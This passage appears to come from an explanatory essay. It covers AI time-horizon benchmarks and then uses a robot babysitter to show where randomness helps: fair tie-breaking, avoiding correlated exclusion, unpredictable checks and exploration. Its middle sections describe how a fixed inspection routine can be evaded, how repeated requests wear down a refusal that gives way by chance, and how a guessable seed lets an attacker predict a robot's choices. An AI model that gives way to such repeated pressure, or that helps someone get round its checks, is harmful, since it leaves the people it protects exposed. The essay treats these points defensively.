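That last figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

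Newer models have much longer horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR data from October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (margin of error 2.7 to 10.4). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. But METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If so, the tasks that models complete reliably have grown longer along with those they complete half the time, but have remained much shorter.

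A 50% success rate can also combine fixed failures, which happen on every attempt, with random ones. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with that last group. METR usually runs six attempts per task, which is too few to establish that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 90% chance of success would pass all six slightly more than half the time.

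Real work seems harder than these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliable performance on messy work is improving far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

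AI models are particularly weak at tasks that call for judgement. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. None of these figures measures childcare, but deciding whether a drowsy child is ill or just tired is more like a task that calls for judgement than like writing software that a computer can check automatically.

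### When chance helps

Chance is useful when the reasons don't favour either option. Suppose two equally ill children need an ambulance and only one ambulance is free. A rule that favours the first name in the alphabet would always send it to Ada and never to Ben, while a coin toss would give each child an equal chance. The luck that seemed to spoil the weighted-random sitter's choice is welcome here, because neither child has a better claim. For small matters that come up every night, such as which twin hears a story first, the sitter can let the twins take turns, which is fair without chance.

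A lottery can also stop the same people from being rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with only about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently and at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so random ranking would be a bad way to hire. But when candidates are nearly equal, drawing lots among them would prevent a small quirk shared by the models from excluding the same person from every job.

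Identical machines may also need randomness to avoid all making the same choice. If 200 robots in one town all break the tie between Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown alphabetically, Dr Ahmed gets 200 calls during an outbreak and Dr Brown gets none. If the robots choose at random, each doctor gets about 100.

Someone who wants to get round a machine can exploit a fixed routine. Suppose the robot sitter looks into the kitchen exactly every 20 minutes, and the boy needs five minutes to raid the biscuit tin. Once he knows the routine, he can start as soon as the robot leaves, and it will never catch him. If the robot instead has a 1 in 20 chance of looking in during any given minute, it still checks every 20 minutes on average, but it catches 23% of the raids. After ten raids, there is a 92% chance that it has caught him at least once.

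But randomness helps an opponent who can keep trying. If the robot sitter always refuses sweets before bed, the boy gains nothing by asking again. If it has a 1% chance of giving in each time, he has a 63% chance of getting sweets within 100 requests. The same applies to a stranger who tries to talk the robot into unlocking the front door. The robot should check the door at varying times but always keep it locked.

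The third use of randomness is learning. Suppose a child sleeps well on 60% of nights when the sitter sings and on 80% when it leaves a light on. A sitter that sings first and then repeats whatever has worked best so far may never try the light. If it never does, it can expect 60 good nights out of 100. If it tries each method on ten nights and then settles on the light, it can expect 78. It could follow a fixed schedule instead of tossing a coin, but a schedule may coincide with something else that affects sleep. If the sitter used the light only at weekends, the child might be sleeping better because of later bedtimes.

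Learning by trying random actions is suitable only when every option is safe. A robot sitter can experiment with lullabies, but it shouldn't occasionally ignore a fever to learn what happens. Engineers can let it try risky actions in a simulation, where no child is at risk, and remove the random choices before it enters a home.

### When pseudo-random numbers are good enough

Pseudo-random numbers are good enough for most of these purposes. A good generator spreads calls between two doctors, or nights between two bedtime methods, as evenly as a quantum device would. Engineers can also repeat a test by using the same seed. A lottery between two children mainly requires that nobody with an interest in the result can choose the seed or predict the next number.

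Each robot needs its own seed, though. If 10,000 weighted-random sitters all shipped with the simple generator described earlier and its seed of 42, every one of them would do nothing on its third feverish night. Failures that looked random in any one house would be identical across the fleet.

A generator must meet a stricter standard when an opponent is trying to predict its output. Anyone who knows the simple generator's rule and sees one number can calculate the next. Modern cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this, but an opponent who guesses the seed can still predict their output. If a robot takes its seed from the time of day in seconds, a burglar has only 86,400 possibilities to try. A secret seed of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to search.

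A program can't create unpredictability from nothing, so its seed has to come from outside. A physical source, such as electrical noise or a quantum device, can supply it. The seed is secure if no opponent can predict or copy the source's readings, even if physics had already determined them. Genuine randomness is necessary only for someone who wants the robot's choice to be undetermined, as a libertarian about free will might. It won't make the robot any less likely to leave a sick child without help.
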